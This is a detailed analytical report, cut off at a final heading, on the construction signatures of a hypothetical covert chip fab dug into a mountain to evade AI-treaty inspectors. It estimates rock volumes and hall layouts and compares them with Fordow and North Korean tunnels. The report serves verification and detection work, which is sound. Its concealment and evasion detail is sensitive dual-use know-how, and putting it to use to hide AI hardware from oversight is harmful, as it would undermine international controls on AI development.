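# Building a Chip Factory Underground: Excavation and Construction Signatures

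## What a hidden fab is and how a rock cavern is dug

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) needs thousands of specialised chips that only a few fabs can produce, so several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit AI by controlling its hardware. Inspectors would watch the fabs, follow each new chip to a registered data centre and check how it is used there. A state that joined such an agreement but wanted to cheat could try to build an undeclared fab, which is one hidden from the inspectors.

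*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of such an agreement. Under its Article VI, a technical body would monitor AI chips from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation. Production would stop at any plant that inspectors could not monitor, and the leading members could cap annual output so that no member built up spare capacity before withdrawing. No agreement known to be in force in December 2026 requires states to declare their fabs, and Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for theirs did not yet exist.

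A hidden fab would harm such a scheme more than a hidden stock of chips would. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that if every new chip is monitored, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. Scher and colleagues estimate that chips last only a few years, so a secret hoard steadily loses value. A secret fab would replenish the hoard, and inspectors would have to keep searching.

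### What the proposals say about undeclared fabs

Most of the writing on verification concerns hidden data centres and gives hidden fabs only a line or two. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) covers them in slightly more detail. A state could under-report what its declared machines produce, slip extra machines into a declared fab or, "theoretically", make chips at an undeclared one. To detect an undeclared fab, Baker proposes watching for signs of secret construction by national technical means, monitoring the sales of companies that supply fabs, and inspecting suspect places on demand. National technical means are a state's own satellites and other sensors, used to check another state's compliance. They include cameras, thermal imagers and synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which can image the ground from a satellite at night and through cloud. Baker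 does not say what the signs of secret fab construction would be.

The nuclear history in the same work gives some idea of who would notice a hidden fab first. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four states. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the lead came mainly or entirely from national intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the IAEA had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. Baker adds that satellite images and similar evidence are typically only suggestive, and that the IAEA needs firmer evidence before it can confidently accuse a state. These four cases are a small sample, and they exclude any facilities that were never found.

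Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that covertly building a chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and that international rules with whistleblower programmes may be enough to expose one. They propose that key chip producers register their plants and that intelligence agencies look for unregistered ones. Satellite imagery, which they rate as highly feasible within a year, may show the construction of fabs and the power infrastructure around them. States already detect underground construction with geophysical sensing, which measures disturbances in the ground. Scher and Thiergart suggest using it to find buried data centres, but warn that it may not distinguish them from other underground work. The same problem would presumably apply to a buried fab.

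Scher and Thiergart base much of their confidence in "very difficult" on the narrow supply chain, especially for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on wafers and which only ASML makes. This argument is unrelated to excavation. A state that could equip a fab from its own industry would escape much of the supplier monitoring, and Scher and colleagues note that China has an emerging domestic supply chain that already produces some notable AI chips. Detecting a hidden fab in such a state would depend more on evidence of construction.

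Koopmanschap and Barten go further and call covert fabs for frontier AI chips infeasible today because such plants are too complex and too large. They expect this to hold for the coming years and then weaken, because a violation will need less computing power as algorithms improve, so a smaller, simpler fab would be enough. They argue that even that fab would be easier to find than the data centres inspectors would by then be looking for. *The Closing Window* (2026) likewise treats new production as considerably easier to track than chips already sold, unless someone invents a way to make AI chips without massive fabs, which remains speculative. Size plausibly makes a fab harder to hide, but Koopmanschap and Barten give no figure for the plant's size, and a large building is much less conspicuous inside a mountain.

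Few proposals take up that possibility. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them and found fab inspections in three, satellite surveillance in six, and geophysical sensing only in Scher and Thiergart's. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) ranks satellite images among the less robust supplements to its main methods, which centre on chips and the people who work with them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) says that remote sensing could detect unauthorised chip manufacturing through its visual and thermal signatures, and lists putting data centres underground as a way to evade remote sensing. But it also notes that the Open Nuclear Network, a non-state group, used commercial satellite images to reveal new tunnelling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site.

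### Why a state would build inside a mountain

One reason to build a fab underground is that the rock hides the building, its machinery and most of the daily activity from overhead cameras. But heat, exhaust and trucks still have to come out at the surface.

The other is protection from attack. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets its members escalate from diplomacy and sanctions to other means of disrupting a prohibited project. For a building on the surface, that can mean bombing. In an example from Baker's nuclear history, Israel bombed Syria's undeclared reactor before Western intelligence agencies had told the IAEA about it.

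A state may build a fab underground to protect it without trying to hide it. Thick rock helps to shield a plant even when its location is known, so a state could declare the fab, admit inspectors and still want the rock overhead in case of war. The excavation of a large cavern is therefore not by itself evidence of cheating. Protection and concealment should, however, lead to different behaviour during construction. A state that seeks only protection can leave its rock heaps and haul roads in plain view, while one that seeks concealment has to disguise both the digging and the finished plant for years.

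### What has to fit inside

Intel's explainer *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* describes a fab 70 feet (21 m) tall with four levels, three of which exist to support the cleanroom. In Intel's description, outside air enters through handling units on the roof, which adjust its temperature and humidity. Fans on the top level, called the fan deck, then drive the air through filters and down through the cleanroom ceiling.

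The cleanroom is the filtered-air floor where about 1,200 tools process the wafers. People there wear full suits to keep hair and flakes of skin off the wafers. On the lithography side of the building, Intel makes the floor of extra-thick concrete and steel because vibration would disturb the equipment. The air leaves through perforated floor tiles to the level below, travels sideways and rises back to the fan deck, where the filters clean it again.

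That lower level is the subfab. It holds the vacuum pumps, transformers, power cabinets and chemical valve boxes that the tools need nearby, along with pipes that carry gases, liquids, waste and exhaust to and from the tools. The subfab of one Intel plant in Oregon covers nearly 700,000 square feet (65,000 m²), according to Intel's *A Sneak Peek at How Factories Work* (2023). The utility level, at the bottom, holds the main pipes and ducts, electrical panels, compressors, and chillers that can weigh 50 tonnes each.

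Air circulates vertically through the four stacked levels and the pumps sit directly beneath the tools, so an underground builder could not spread the levels along a set of low tunnels without redesigning the plant. The straightforward solution is a hall tall enough for the whole stack. The reference fab, a notional plant used for example calculations, has a 23,000 m² cleanroom in a building 21 m tall, which gives a volume of about 0.5 million m³.

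An ordinary fab on the surface also requires a large excavation. Intel reports that building one takes three to five years and about 6,000 construction workers, who remove more than 1 million m³ of soil and rock and pour 600,000 m³ of concrete. That much concrete would more than fill the reference fab, so Intel's totals must describe a larger plant or an entire site and are a poor guide to the size of a cavern.

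### How crews dig the cavern

Engineers have a well-tested method for digging large halls in hard rock. *Excavation of a 69-m diameter and 94-m high cavern* (Asaoka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) documents its recent use in Japan in detail, for the hall that will house Hyper-Kamiokande, a neutrino detector under about 600 m of rock. The hall is an upright cylinder beneath a dome. A fab would need a different shape, but the order of work is much the same.

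Builders investigate the rock before digging the cavern. At Hyper-Kamiokande, crews dug 96 m of small exploratory tunnels and drilled 725 m of boreholes to map weak layers and measure the stress in the rock. The main digging then starts at a portal, the surface entrance to an access tunnel that leads to the cavern site.

Crews began digging the Hyper-Kamiokande access tunnel in May 2021 by drill and blast, the standard method in hard rock. In each round, the crew drills holes in the rock face, loads them with explosive, fires the charges and clears away the broken rock. It then knocks down any loose pieces, sprays concrete onto the surface and fixes rock bolts, which are steel bars set into drilled holes to hold the rock together. Each round lengthened the tunnel by 3 to 4 m. Crews then dug tunnels to the top and bottom of the planned cylindrical cavern, because they needed to work at the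 roof and remove rock from below.

Crews dig and secure the roof before they excavate the rest of the cavern. In a long hall, they drive a tunnel called the top heading along the upper part, widen it, and secure the roof while they can still reach it from a floor a few metres down. For the same step at Hyper-Kamiokande, crews dug a spiral tunnel to the crown of the dome, which they enlarged ring by ring after work on the dome started in November 2022. Sprayed concrete and anchors, which are steel cables tensioned deep in the rock, provided the permanent support. The designers counted the rock bolts only towards safety during the work.

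Once the roof is secure, crews dig out the rest from the top down in horizontal slices called benches. Hyper-Kamiokande needed 19 benches, each 3 to 4 m high. Crews dropped the broken rock down a vertical shaft to a tunnel at the base, where trucks collected it. They blasted at shift changes so that clearing the area didn't cut into working hours. They completed the excavation in July 2025.

Crews must dig more cautiously in weaker rock. Water Power Magazine reproduces guidelines, after Bieniawski (1989), for tunnels 10 m wide. In very good rock, crews can blast the full face 3 m at a time and place bolts only in particular spots. In fair rock, they should use a top heading and bench, begin supporting the roof after every blast, and install 4 m bolts every 1.5 m with 50 to 100 mm of sprayed concrete overhead. A fab hall would be wider and need more support. The Japanese engineers also had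 a good site. Most of the rock was high quality, and hardly any water came in, probably because old mine tunnels nearby had drained the ground. A state that picks its mountain for secrecy or cover may have to accept worse conditions.

A cavern's width is limited because, as Asaoka and colleagues explain, the stability of its roof depends on its span, or unsupported width, rather than its length. Hyper-Kamiokande has a span of 69 m, and an Olympic ice hall at Gjøvik in Norway has a span of 61 m. Underground power stations are narrower but can be very long. The one at Baihetan in China is 34 m wide, 89 m high and 438 m long, roughly 1.3 million m³. Halls taller than a fab already exist, and a designer who needs more floor can lengthen the hall or dig a second one at a safe distance, with less risk than widening the first. This comparison omits military caverns, for which there are no public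 data.

In-place volume is the volume of the rock before crews dig it, which equals the space left underground. It is easy to confuse with the volume of spoil, the broken rock that crews bring out, which takes up more room because of the gaps between the pieces. The swell factor is the volume of loose spoil divided by its in-place volume, and 1.5 is a reasonable assumption for hard rock. Hyper-Kamiokande's in-place volume was 479,000 m³, of which the main cavern accounted for 321,000 m³ and access tunnels and auxiliary rooms for the rest. At a swell factor of 1.5, the excavation would have produced about 720,000 m³ of spoil.

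During fit-out, which follows the digging, crews pour the floors, put up the steel frame, install ducts, pipes and cables, and bring in the tools. Every beam, chiller and load of concrete has to arrive through a tunnel or a shaft, so the builders must make at least one of these routes big enough for the largest item. The lithography machines would presumably have to wait until all blasting nearby ended. The fab would also need a passage through the rock for the air that a surface fab draws in through its roof.

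## How much rock a fab would displace

A builder who puts a fab inside a mountain has to remove rock for the building, the arched roof above it and the access tunnels. The reference fab's dimensions come from Intel's public fact sheet *What does it take to build a fab?*, which lists each of the company's fabs at 250,000 square feet (about 23,000 m²) or more and 70 feet (21 m) tall. Multiplying the area by the height gives a building volume of 483,000 m³.

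Intel does not say whether the 250,000 square feet (about 23,000 m²) is the area of the cleanroom or of all four levels combined, but its other figures point to the cleanroom. Intel says four American football fields would fit inside one of its cleanrooms, and four fields with their end zones cover about 21,400 m². In a 23,000 m² cleanroom, Intel's 1,200 tools would have 19 m² each, including aisles. Semiconductor Digest, a trade magazine, reports a similar example from an executive at Exyte, a contractor that has worked on close to 300 fabs. That fab has 2,000 tools in a 40,000 m² cleanroom, or 20 m² each. If Intel's figure covered all four levels, each tool would have only about 5 m².

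A 23,000 m² cleanroom is on the small side for a leading plant. TSMC (2022), the Taiwanese chipmaker, describes cleanrooms of 58,000 m² as about twice the size of those in a standard fab for logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory), which implies about 29,000 m² for a standard one. Intel's newest plants are probably also larger than its stated minimum, since Intel now quotes about 600,000 m³ of concrete for a single factory, the same amount as Exyte's 40,000 m² example. The construction magazine ENR reports that Intel's Fab 42 in Arizona, which opened in 2020 with 1,300 tools, took only 92,000 m³. The reference fab therefore resembles Fab 42 more than the plants Intel has built since.

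The height is less certain than the floor area. Intel gives a single figure and does not say whether it includes any levels below ground. Exyte's *Delivering complex fabs with speed and precision* describes a recent plant in Dresden with a 22,000 m² cleanroom, very close in size to the reference fab's, where vertical shafts about 45 m high carry gases and chemicals. The two heights are not directly comparable, because the Dresden site was cramped and Exyte stacked equipment that other fabs keep in separate buildings. Still, 21 m is unlikely to be an overestimate for a conventional design.

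### What limits the width of a hall

Above ground, a cleanroom can be one wide room. A square cleanroom of 23,000 m² would be 152 m on each side, more than twice the 69 m span of the Hyper-Kamiokande cavern, so an underground builder has to divide the floor among several long halls.

Natural cracks, which engineers call joints, divide rock into blocks. Rock is strong when squeezed but weak under tension. Above an arched opening, the surrounding pressure squeezes the blocks together, and they pass the load sideways into the walls. If the roof is too flat for its width, the middle goes into tension and blocks can fall out. A wider roof also crosses more joints and exposes larger loose blocks.

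The Geotechnical Engineering Office's *Guide to Cavern Engineering* (2018), the Hong Kong government's manual for cavern builders, treats width as largely a matter of cost. The cost of supporting a cavern's roof typically rises faster with span than it does in a surface building. Height also adds cost, because a flat vertical wall cannot act as an arch and tends to become unstable as it gets taller. The manual recommends comparing these costs for the particular rock before fixing the shape of a hall.

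Most large halls in its list of built caverns are between 15 and 35 m wide. Hong Kong's caverns are up to 27 m wide. The oil storage caverns at Jurong in Singapore are 20 m wide, and the largest cavern at the Dinorwig hydroelectric station in Wales is 23.5 m wide. A detector hall at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is 35 m wide but only 56 m long.

Chinese hydropower builders have excavated halls about that wide and much longer, so the dimensions of a fab hall would not be unusual for a state with this industry. The floor of the left-bank hall at Baihetan covers about 15,400 m², two thirds of the area of the reference cleanroom, based on the dimensions in China Daily's *World's largest underground powerhouse capped in China* (2020). The same project has a round surge chamber, which absorbs pressure changes in the water tunnels and is 48 m across and 100 m high, according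 to the Chinese engineering company HDEC.

Good rock can support a roof spanning 61 m, as it does at the Gjøvik ice hall. According to the Norwegian Tunnelling Society's *The Principles of Norwegian Tunnelling* (2017), the hall's designers measured the stress in the rock before committing to the plan. At the depth of the hall, the weight of the rock above produces a vertical stress of less than 1 megapascal (MPa), but geological forces squeeze the rock horizontally at 3 to 5 MPa, which clamps the roof together. After the full span was open, the roof had sunk by only about 7 mm, and the rock at mid-span was still in compression. Of the eight roof bolts fitted with gauges, only three carried any measurable load.

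The Society concludes that fairly light support is enough for spans of 50 to 60 m if the horizontal stress is high enough. A state that chose its mountain for other reasons could not count on that stress, so it is safer to assume a narrower hall.

### Fitting the cleanroom into four halls

A span of 25 m is within ordinary practice. At that width, 23,000 m² of floor needs 920 m of hall, which could be split into four parallel halls, each 230 m long. The Geotechnical Engineering Office lists an underground quarry at Ytre Arna, near Bergen in Norway, with chambers of similar size, 25 m wide, 50 m high and 250 m long.

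Solid rock pillars have to remain between the halls to support the mountain above. The Hong Kong manual gives a typical pillar width of 0.5 to 1 times the cavern's span or height, whichever is greater. A fab hall would be 26 m high at the crown, so the pillars would be 13 to 26 m wide. Four halls and three pillars would occupy a block about 230 m long and 140 to 180 m wide, but the pillars don't add to the volume of rock excavated.

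An arched roof adds to the volume of rock excavated. The manual's starting point is an arch that rises by one fifth of the span, or 5 m for a hall 25 m wide. A circular arc of that width and rise encloses 86 m² in cross-section, or about 80,000 m³ over 920 m of hall. A flatter roof would reduce this volume, but the manual warns of more instability and more rockfalls during blasting. A builder could use part of the space in the arch for air ducts.

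With the same proportions, the volume of rock in the roof is about 0.137 times the span times the floor area. The table shows this volume for four spans that builders have used, keeping the floor at 23,000 m².

| Span | Halls needed | Rock in the roof arches |
|---|---|---|
| 18 m | Six, each 213 m long | 57,000 m³ |
| 25 m | Four, each 230 m long | 79,000 m³ |
| 34 m | Two, each 338 m long | 107,000 m³ |
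| 61 m | One, 377 m long | 193,000 m³ |

Varying the span between 18 and 34 m changes the total by only about 50,000 m³, but it has a much larger effect on how hard the roof is to support and how well the fab works. Wafers move back and forth between different kinds of tool many times, so a cleanroom split into four strips would need clean passages through the pillars. The Geotechnical Engineering Office warns that such junctions concentrate stress and weaken a cavern. A designer would therefore have to weigh the production benefits of fewer, wider halls against the difficulty of supporting their roofs.

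The Gjøvik cavern provides a check on this estimate. It is 25 m high, and its 61 by 95 m floor has almost exactly the same area as one 25 by 230 m fab hall. Its builders excavated 140,000 m³ in total, so four such caverns would require 560,000 m³, compared with the 562,000 m³ calculated for the four fab halls with their arches. The match is partly luck, since Gjøvik's roof has a different shape and a 21 m building might not fit near its walls, but it rules out a large error.

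### Access tunnels

The Geotechnical Engineering Office suggests double-lane access tunnels for large schemes with several caverns, so that loaded and empty trucks can pass, and a gradient no steeper than 1 in 7. It gives no standard cross-section, but about 60 m² is reasonable, or a tunnel roughly 9 m wide and 7 m high. That would also be large enough for most of the fab's equipment. In Dresden, Exyte delivered much of the pipework in finished modules of about 7 by 3 m. It also lowered pipe sections 18 to 20 m long through the open roof. In a cavern, a crew would have to bring these sections in lengthwise and turn them upright inside the hall.

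The tunnel length can be estimated from the layout. Crews need to reach both the top and the bottom of every hall, and in long halls they may want to work from both ends. Four cross-tunnels, one at each end of both levels, would each be about 160 m long and total 640 m. A ramp between the levels adds about 130 m at the maximum gradient. If two 600 m tunnels connect this network to the surface, the total is about 2 km, or 120,000 m³ of rock. If those two tunnels run level into a 30° slope, the halls would be under roughly 350 m of rock.

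Completed projects suggest that this allowance is low:

- At Hyper-Kamiokande, access tunnels and auxiliary rooms took up 158,000 m³, about half as much as the main cavern. The same ratio would give the fab about 280,000 m³.
- Jurong's first phase has 9 km of tunnels for 1.47 million m³ of storage. In proportion, the fab would need about 3.4 km, or 210,000 m³.
- Hong Kong's Stanley sewage works, a much smaller scheme, has three caverns of 15 by 17 by 120 m and about 450 m of access and ventilation tunnels and shafts. The same proportion would give the fab 2.8 km, or about 165,000 m³.

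None of these closely matches the fab. Hyper-Kamiokande is deeper and has a dome that needed its own spiral tunnel, and Jurong's caverns are below the seabed. But all three ratios are higher than the fab's, and a builder who wanted deeper cover or more exits would need longer tunnels.

The building (483,000 m³), the roof arches (79,000 m³) and 2 km of tunnel (120,000 m³) add up to 682,000 m³, or about 0.7 million m³. With the access ratios from the completed projects, the total would be between 0.73 and 0.84 million m³. These volumes are for rock in place. Once excavated, 0.7 million m³ of rock would take up about 1 million m³ as loose spoil.

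Surface fabs need excavations of similar size. Intel's fact sheet gives a little over 0.75 million m³ for each of two fabs, but Intel reuses the excavated material in the open on the same site.

### What the total leaves out

The calculation assumes the building fills the hall from wall to wall, but builders usually leave a gap to drain water and inspect the rock. The National Archives of Norway, for example, occupy a four-storey building inside a cavern, with a screen under the rock roof to catch drips. A gap of 1 m along each side of the four halls would add about 40,000 m³, and a foundation 1 m thick would add another 23,000 m³. Blasting also breaks some rock outside the planned outline.

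A larger omission is the support plant outside the main building. The Dresden project has a 22,000 m² cleanroom and a central utilities building with 40,000 m² of floor space. An underground fab would need room in or near the mountain for chillers, wastewater treatment, water storage and electrical distribution, along with any offices.

The ratio of total floor area to cleanroom area gives a rough measure of what is missing from the reference fab. TSMC (2018) planned the first three phases of its Fab 18 with 950,000 m² of floor and a little over 160,000 m² of cleanroom, a ratio of nearly 6 to 1. In Dresden, the ratio for the fab and the utilities building together is 5.4 to 1. Intel's Fab 42 has about 121,000 m² of floor, and at 20 m² per tool its cleanroom would be about 26,000 m², a ratio of 4.6 to 1. The reference fab has four levels, so its ratio is 4 to 1.

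The reference fab would need about 40,000 m² of extra floor to match Dresden's utilities building. Stacking this floor three storeys high in halls of the same shape would add about 0.3 million m³, bringing the total to about 1 million m³. This probably overstates the addition, because Intel's bottom level already contains chillers and compressors. The support plant can go below ground, as in Dresden, where Exyte put most of the technical infrastructure underground because it had no room to spread out.

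### A chip factory already inside a mountain

One company has already built a small fab in rock, at Sargans in Switzerland. Amberg Engineering's *Underground Chip Factory* describes the project, which started in 2007 and opened in 2009. The main cavern is 18 m high, 18 m wide and 100 m long, with a smaller one beside it. Amberg Group's *Subsurface space* identifies the owner as Espros Photonics Corporation, which wanted a place free of vibration, with a stable temperature and humidity. According to the Geotechnical Engineering Office, the deciding factor was that vibration-sensitive equipment was cheaper to install there.

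Jacqueline Hewett's profile of the company puts its main cleanroom at 2,700 m². Amberg Engineering gives the amount of excavated material as 50,000, without a unit. The unit is probably cubic metres, since the main cavern alone is about 32,000 m³. If so, the builders removed between 18 and 19 m³ of rock per square metre of cleanroom, compared with about 30 m³ for the reference fab.

The Swiss plant's design and site may explain the difference. Its hall is 8 m lower at the crown, and parts of the site have little rock overhead, so the access tunnels could be short. The main cavern has only 1,800 m² of floor, so the cleanroom must also use a second level or the smaller cavern. At the Swiss ratio, a 23,000 m² cleanroom would require excavating about 0.43 million m³ of rock. That is a sensible lower bound for a fab of this size, although a state that feared bombing would want more rock overhead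 than Espros did. The Swiss plant makes light sensors and 3D cameras, so it is weak evidence on whether a large fab for AI processors would work underground.

### From a pilot line to a TSMC site

The same method works for fabs of other sizes. Each case below uses halls 25 m wide with walls 21 m high. Each has 1.2 km of tunnel to the surface and 200 m of internal tunnel per hall, as in the reference fab.

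The wafer output figure comes from TSMC's plans for Fab 18. The company expected the first three phases to produce more than 1 million 12-inch (300 mm) wafers a year from a little over 160,000 m² of cleanroom, or about 6 wafers a year per square metre. TSMC later put the cleanroom area at 58,000 m² for each of the site's eight phases, or 464,000 m² in all.

| Fab | Cleanroom | Halls | Rock in place | Wafers a year |
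|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research pilot line | 3,000 m² | One, 120 m long | 0.16 million m³ | Well under 19,000 |
| Reference fab | 23,000 m² | Four, 230 m long | 0.7 million m³ | About 140,000 |
| Exyte's large fab | 40,000 m² | Seven, 230 m long | 1.1 million m³ | About 250,000 |
| TSMC Fab 18, phases 1 to 3 | 160,000 m² | 28, 230 m long | 4.3 million m³ | About 1 million |

Building all eight phases of Fab 18 underground would displace more than 12 million m³ of rock. Nobody would plausibly try to hide either version of that site in one mountain, and a state would have little reason to, since the largest fabs are built to supply a world market.

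The output column is less reliable than the volumes. TSMC's figure is for its 5-nanometre process, using the best available equipment in a high-volume plant. A state using domestic tools would probably get fewer wafers from the same floor area, and a larger share of its chips might fail. Research lines produce the fewest wafers for their floor area because they have few copies of each tool and keep changing what they make. Tampere University's *1,300 Square Meters of Cleanroom Space at Hervanta Campus* (2025), for instance, describes a planned Finnish pilot line for developing and packaging components.

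In the pilot-line case, more than half of the rock comes from the access tunnels. A builder who accepted a single 600 m entrance could reduce the total to about 0.12 million m³. Below a certain size, the volume depends more on the fab's depth than on its size.

### Which assumption matters most

The building's height has a moderate effect. If a designer could fit the four levels into 15 m, the reference fab would displace 0.54 million m³, about a fifth less. A building 30 m tall would raise the total to about 0.9 million m³. The top level, which Intel describes as the tallest of the four, is the obvious place to save height.

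Leaving utilities on the surface saves a similar amount. If the bottom level takes up a quarter of the height, moving all of it outside would reduce the total to about 0.57 million m³, but the subfab would have to stay beneath the tools. The state would also lose some secrecy, since it would have to explain or disguise a large utility plant next to a tunnel. Putting everything underground gives the figure of about 1 million m³.

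Changing these choices one at a time keeps the rock displaced by a 23,000 m² fab between roughly 0.5 and 1 million m³. The size of the cleanroom, which depends on how many chips the state wants, matters far more. Across the sizes in the table, the volume ranges from 0.16 to 4.3 million m³.

A cheating state might not want many chips by commercial standards. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 60 processors of 800 mm², close to the largest size that lithography machines can print in one piece. If half worked, the reference fab would make about 4 million a year. A pilot line with a tenth of TSMC's output per square metre would still make more than 50,000 a year, which could be a serious violation of an agreement that tracks every new chip.

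The range of equipment a fab needs may stop a state from building one that small. At 20 m² per tool, a 3,000 m² cleanroom holds about 150 tools. A fab needs at least one of every type its process uses, and a single breakdown can stop production if there is no duplicate. Neither the Swiss plant nor the Finnish pilot line shows that 150 tools are enough to make an advanced processor from start to finish. The smallest workable fab for AI chips could therefore be several times larger than a pilot line, but still much smaller than the reference fab.

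A state could also divide production among several mountains. Each site would have to be a complete small fab, because wafers pass through the same types of tool repeatedly. Four sites with one 230 m hall each would displace about 0.22 million m³ per site, or about 0.9 million m³ in total. That is a third more than the single site, and the state would need extra tools and staff, but no single excavation would be much larger than the one for a pilot line.

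## How the volume compares with Fordow, Kumchang-ri and Chinese underground bases

States have dug factories, reactors, aircraft shelters and missile bases into mountains, often in secret. The volumes attributed to them range from about a twentieth to about 260 times the reference fab's 0.7 million m³. Very few of these figures come from measurements taken inside, and most are estimates based on satellite images, press reports or stolen plans. Some may count loose spoil instead of rock in place, which would overstate the space underground by half.

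### A hidden enrichment plant at Fordow

Fordow is a uranium enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain near Qom and kept secret until 2009. It is the closest precedent in purpose for an undeclared fab, because it is a factory full of delicate machines that a state hid from inspectors. Its floor plan is public because Israel seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents in Tehran in 2018.

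*The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* (Albright, Pabian and Stricker, 2019) describes a drawing from the archive that shows a hall 250 m long and 13 m wide for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The plans' captions refer to drilling and excavation, so 13 m is probably the width of the opening in the rock. In other drawings, the planners worked out how many centrifuges would fit into a rectangle 228 m long and 10 or 12 m wide.

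The plan appears to be a fair guide to what Iran built. Albright and Pabian (2018) laid it over satellite images in *It Fits! Qom Site Layout* and found that it matched the tunnel entrances. In *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes*, Albright and Faragasso (2025) note that Iran modified the design somewhat, but they could still line up the entrances and the ventilation shaft. They also describe a second main hall for equipment, at right angles to the first, and a central hallway leading to both. The finished plant is probably slightly larger than the plan, since inspectors found Iranian crews cutting away more rock in 2009 to fit bigger equipment.

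The published dimensions do not include a ceiling height, so any volume depends on assumptions. Cotovio and Lendon, in *Built inside a mountain and hardened against bunker-busting bombs*, report five tunnels into the mountain and an estimated 80 to 90 m of cover over the main halls. On a 30° slope, a level tunnel has to run about 150 m to get under that much rock. The planners also included side pockets to catch the blast and debris from a bomb at the entrance, which would add to the length. With an 8 m ceiling and tunnels 6 m wide and 6 m high, a reasonable reconstruction is:

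- **Centrifuge hall:** 250 m × 13 m × 8 m = 26,000 m³.
- **Equipment hall,** assumed to be half as long: 125 m × 13 m × 8 m = 13,000 m³.
- **Five entrance tunnels,** assumed to be 250 m each: 1,250 m × 36 m² = 45,000 m³.
- **Central hallway and blast pockets,** assumed to total 250 m: 250 m × 36 m² = 9,000 m³.

The total is 93,000 m³, or about 13% of the reference fab. More than half of it is tunnel, so the estimate depends heavily on the guess about the entrances. With 6 m ceilings, 150 m entrance tunnels and a tunnel cross-section of 25 m², the total falls to about 54,000 m³. With 10 m ceilings, an equipment hall as long as the centrifuge hall, 350 m entrance tunnels and a cross-section of 50 m², it rises to about 165,000 m³, which is still less than a quarter of the reference fab.

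The centrifuge hall has 3,250 m² of floor, slightly more than the 3,000 m² pilot line considered earlier. The pilot line would still displace more rock, about 0.16 million m³, because its hall has to be 21 m tall, not counting the roof arch.

Fordow could be this small because centrifuges need very little room. Albright and colleagues estimate that one of the planned layouts held 3,024 of them, or about 1 m² of hall per machine. A fab needs about 20 m² of cleanroom per tool, plus the levels above and below. According to the archive, Iran expected the plant to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one or two bombs a year. An enrichment plant can therefore matter a great deal at a size where a fab would be only a research line. Iran hid Fordow for several years, but that does not show that a state could hide an excavation seven times larger.

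### Kumchang-ri and other North Korean tunnels

In the late 1990s, the United States suspected North Korea of building a nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri, in the country's north-west. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Kumchangni*, cites South Korean reports that put the excavation at 400,000 m³, enough for a 200-megawatt-class reactor. That would be nearly 60% of the reference fab's volume.

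It is unclear whether anyone measured the underground space. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* reports that some observers thought the site could hold a reactor because so much soil had been excavated. If the 400,000 m³ is an estimate of loose spoil, the underground space would be about 270,000 m³, or just under 40% of the reference fab.

American experts who inspected Kumchang-ri in May 1999 found an almost complete excavation, mostly bare rock tunnels. They concluded that its size and layout made it unsuitable for a plutonium reactor, though North Korea could adapt it with substantial modifications. The South Korean reports may have been roughly right about the volume but wrong about what would fit, because a long set of narrow tunnels can have the same total volume as the large open hall a reactor needs. The findings that the Federation of American Scientists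 reproduces do not include a measured volume, so 400,000 m³ remains an unconfirmed press figure.

North Korea has many other underground sites, but volume figures for them are scarce. Bogle (2022), in *The Largest Underground Sites in North Korea*, counts more than 2,500 publicly verified sites and describes 14 of the largest. For about half of these, Bogle estimates floor area from the positions of entrances visible in satellite images. The estimate for the Tonghungsan Machine Plant, a suspected missile-parts factory, is at least 291,000 m², nearly 13 times the area of the reference cleanroom. Bogle cautions that the usable space would be smaller, because builders leave rock standing between the galleries and may have to avoid weak ground.

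Sonjesan, a complex of unknown purpose north-east of Pyongyang, provides a way to check how much smaller the floor area is. Its four entrances enclose about 95,700 m². Bogle also measured the spoil heaps there and concluded that crews had removed at least 100,000 m³ of material. If that is loose rock, it came from about 67,000 m³ of tunnels, which at 4 m high would have only about 17,000 m² of floor, less than a fifth of the area between the entrances. The floor area could be larger if crews took some of the spoil away, as they have at many North Korean sites. But the gap is large enough that areas drawn between entrances should be treated as upper limits on floor area at best.

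Bogle estimates that the underground shelter at Nuchon air base has at least 18,450 m² of floor in a tunnel 575 m long, and that the one at Taetan air base has 19,000 m² in a tunnel about 540 m long. These areas imply tunnels 32 to 35 m wide, which is wider than the reference fab's halls, with about 80% of its cleanroom floor area. Bogle does not explain the width, and a MiG-21 fighter of the kind based at Nuchon has a wingspan of only about 7 m. A tunnel of the same length at Nuchon that was 15 m wide and 10 m high would have about 8,600 m² of floor and a volume of 86,000 m³, close to the estimate for Fordow.

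Two other North Korean sites have very wide openings. At Kyongje-dong, builders made two bunkers with entrances 40 m wide, probably for helicopters. The bunkers are only about 60 m long and are covered with earth, so they are little evidence of whether North Korea can support a rock roof that wide. Near Hamhung, crews worked from 1996 until at least 2008 on a tunnel with a face about 45 m wide, then abandoned it. Bogle suspects leaks or collapses deeper in the mountain but does not rule out that the site was a mine.

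The tunnels at Punggye-ri, where North Korea tests nuclear weapons, are much smaller. According to 38 North's *North Korea's Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2017), the largest spoil heap at the site was about 100 m long and 40 m wide. Even if the heap had filled that whole rectangle to an average depth of 10 m, it would have held 40,000 m³ of loose rock, from about 27,000 m³ underground, which is 4% of the volume of the reference fab. A tunnelling project can attract years of close attention from outside analysts while moving far less rock than a fab would.

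### Project 816

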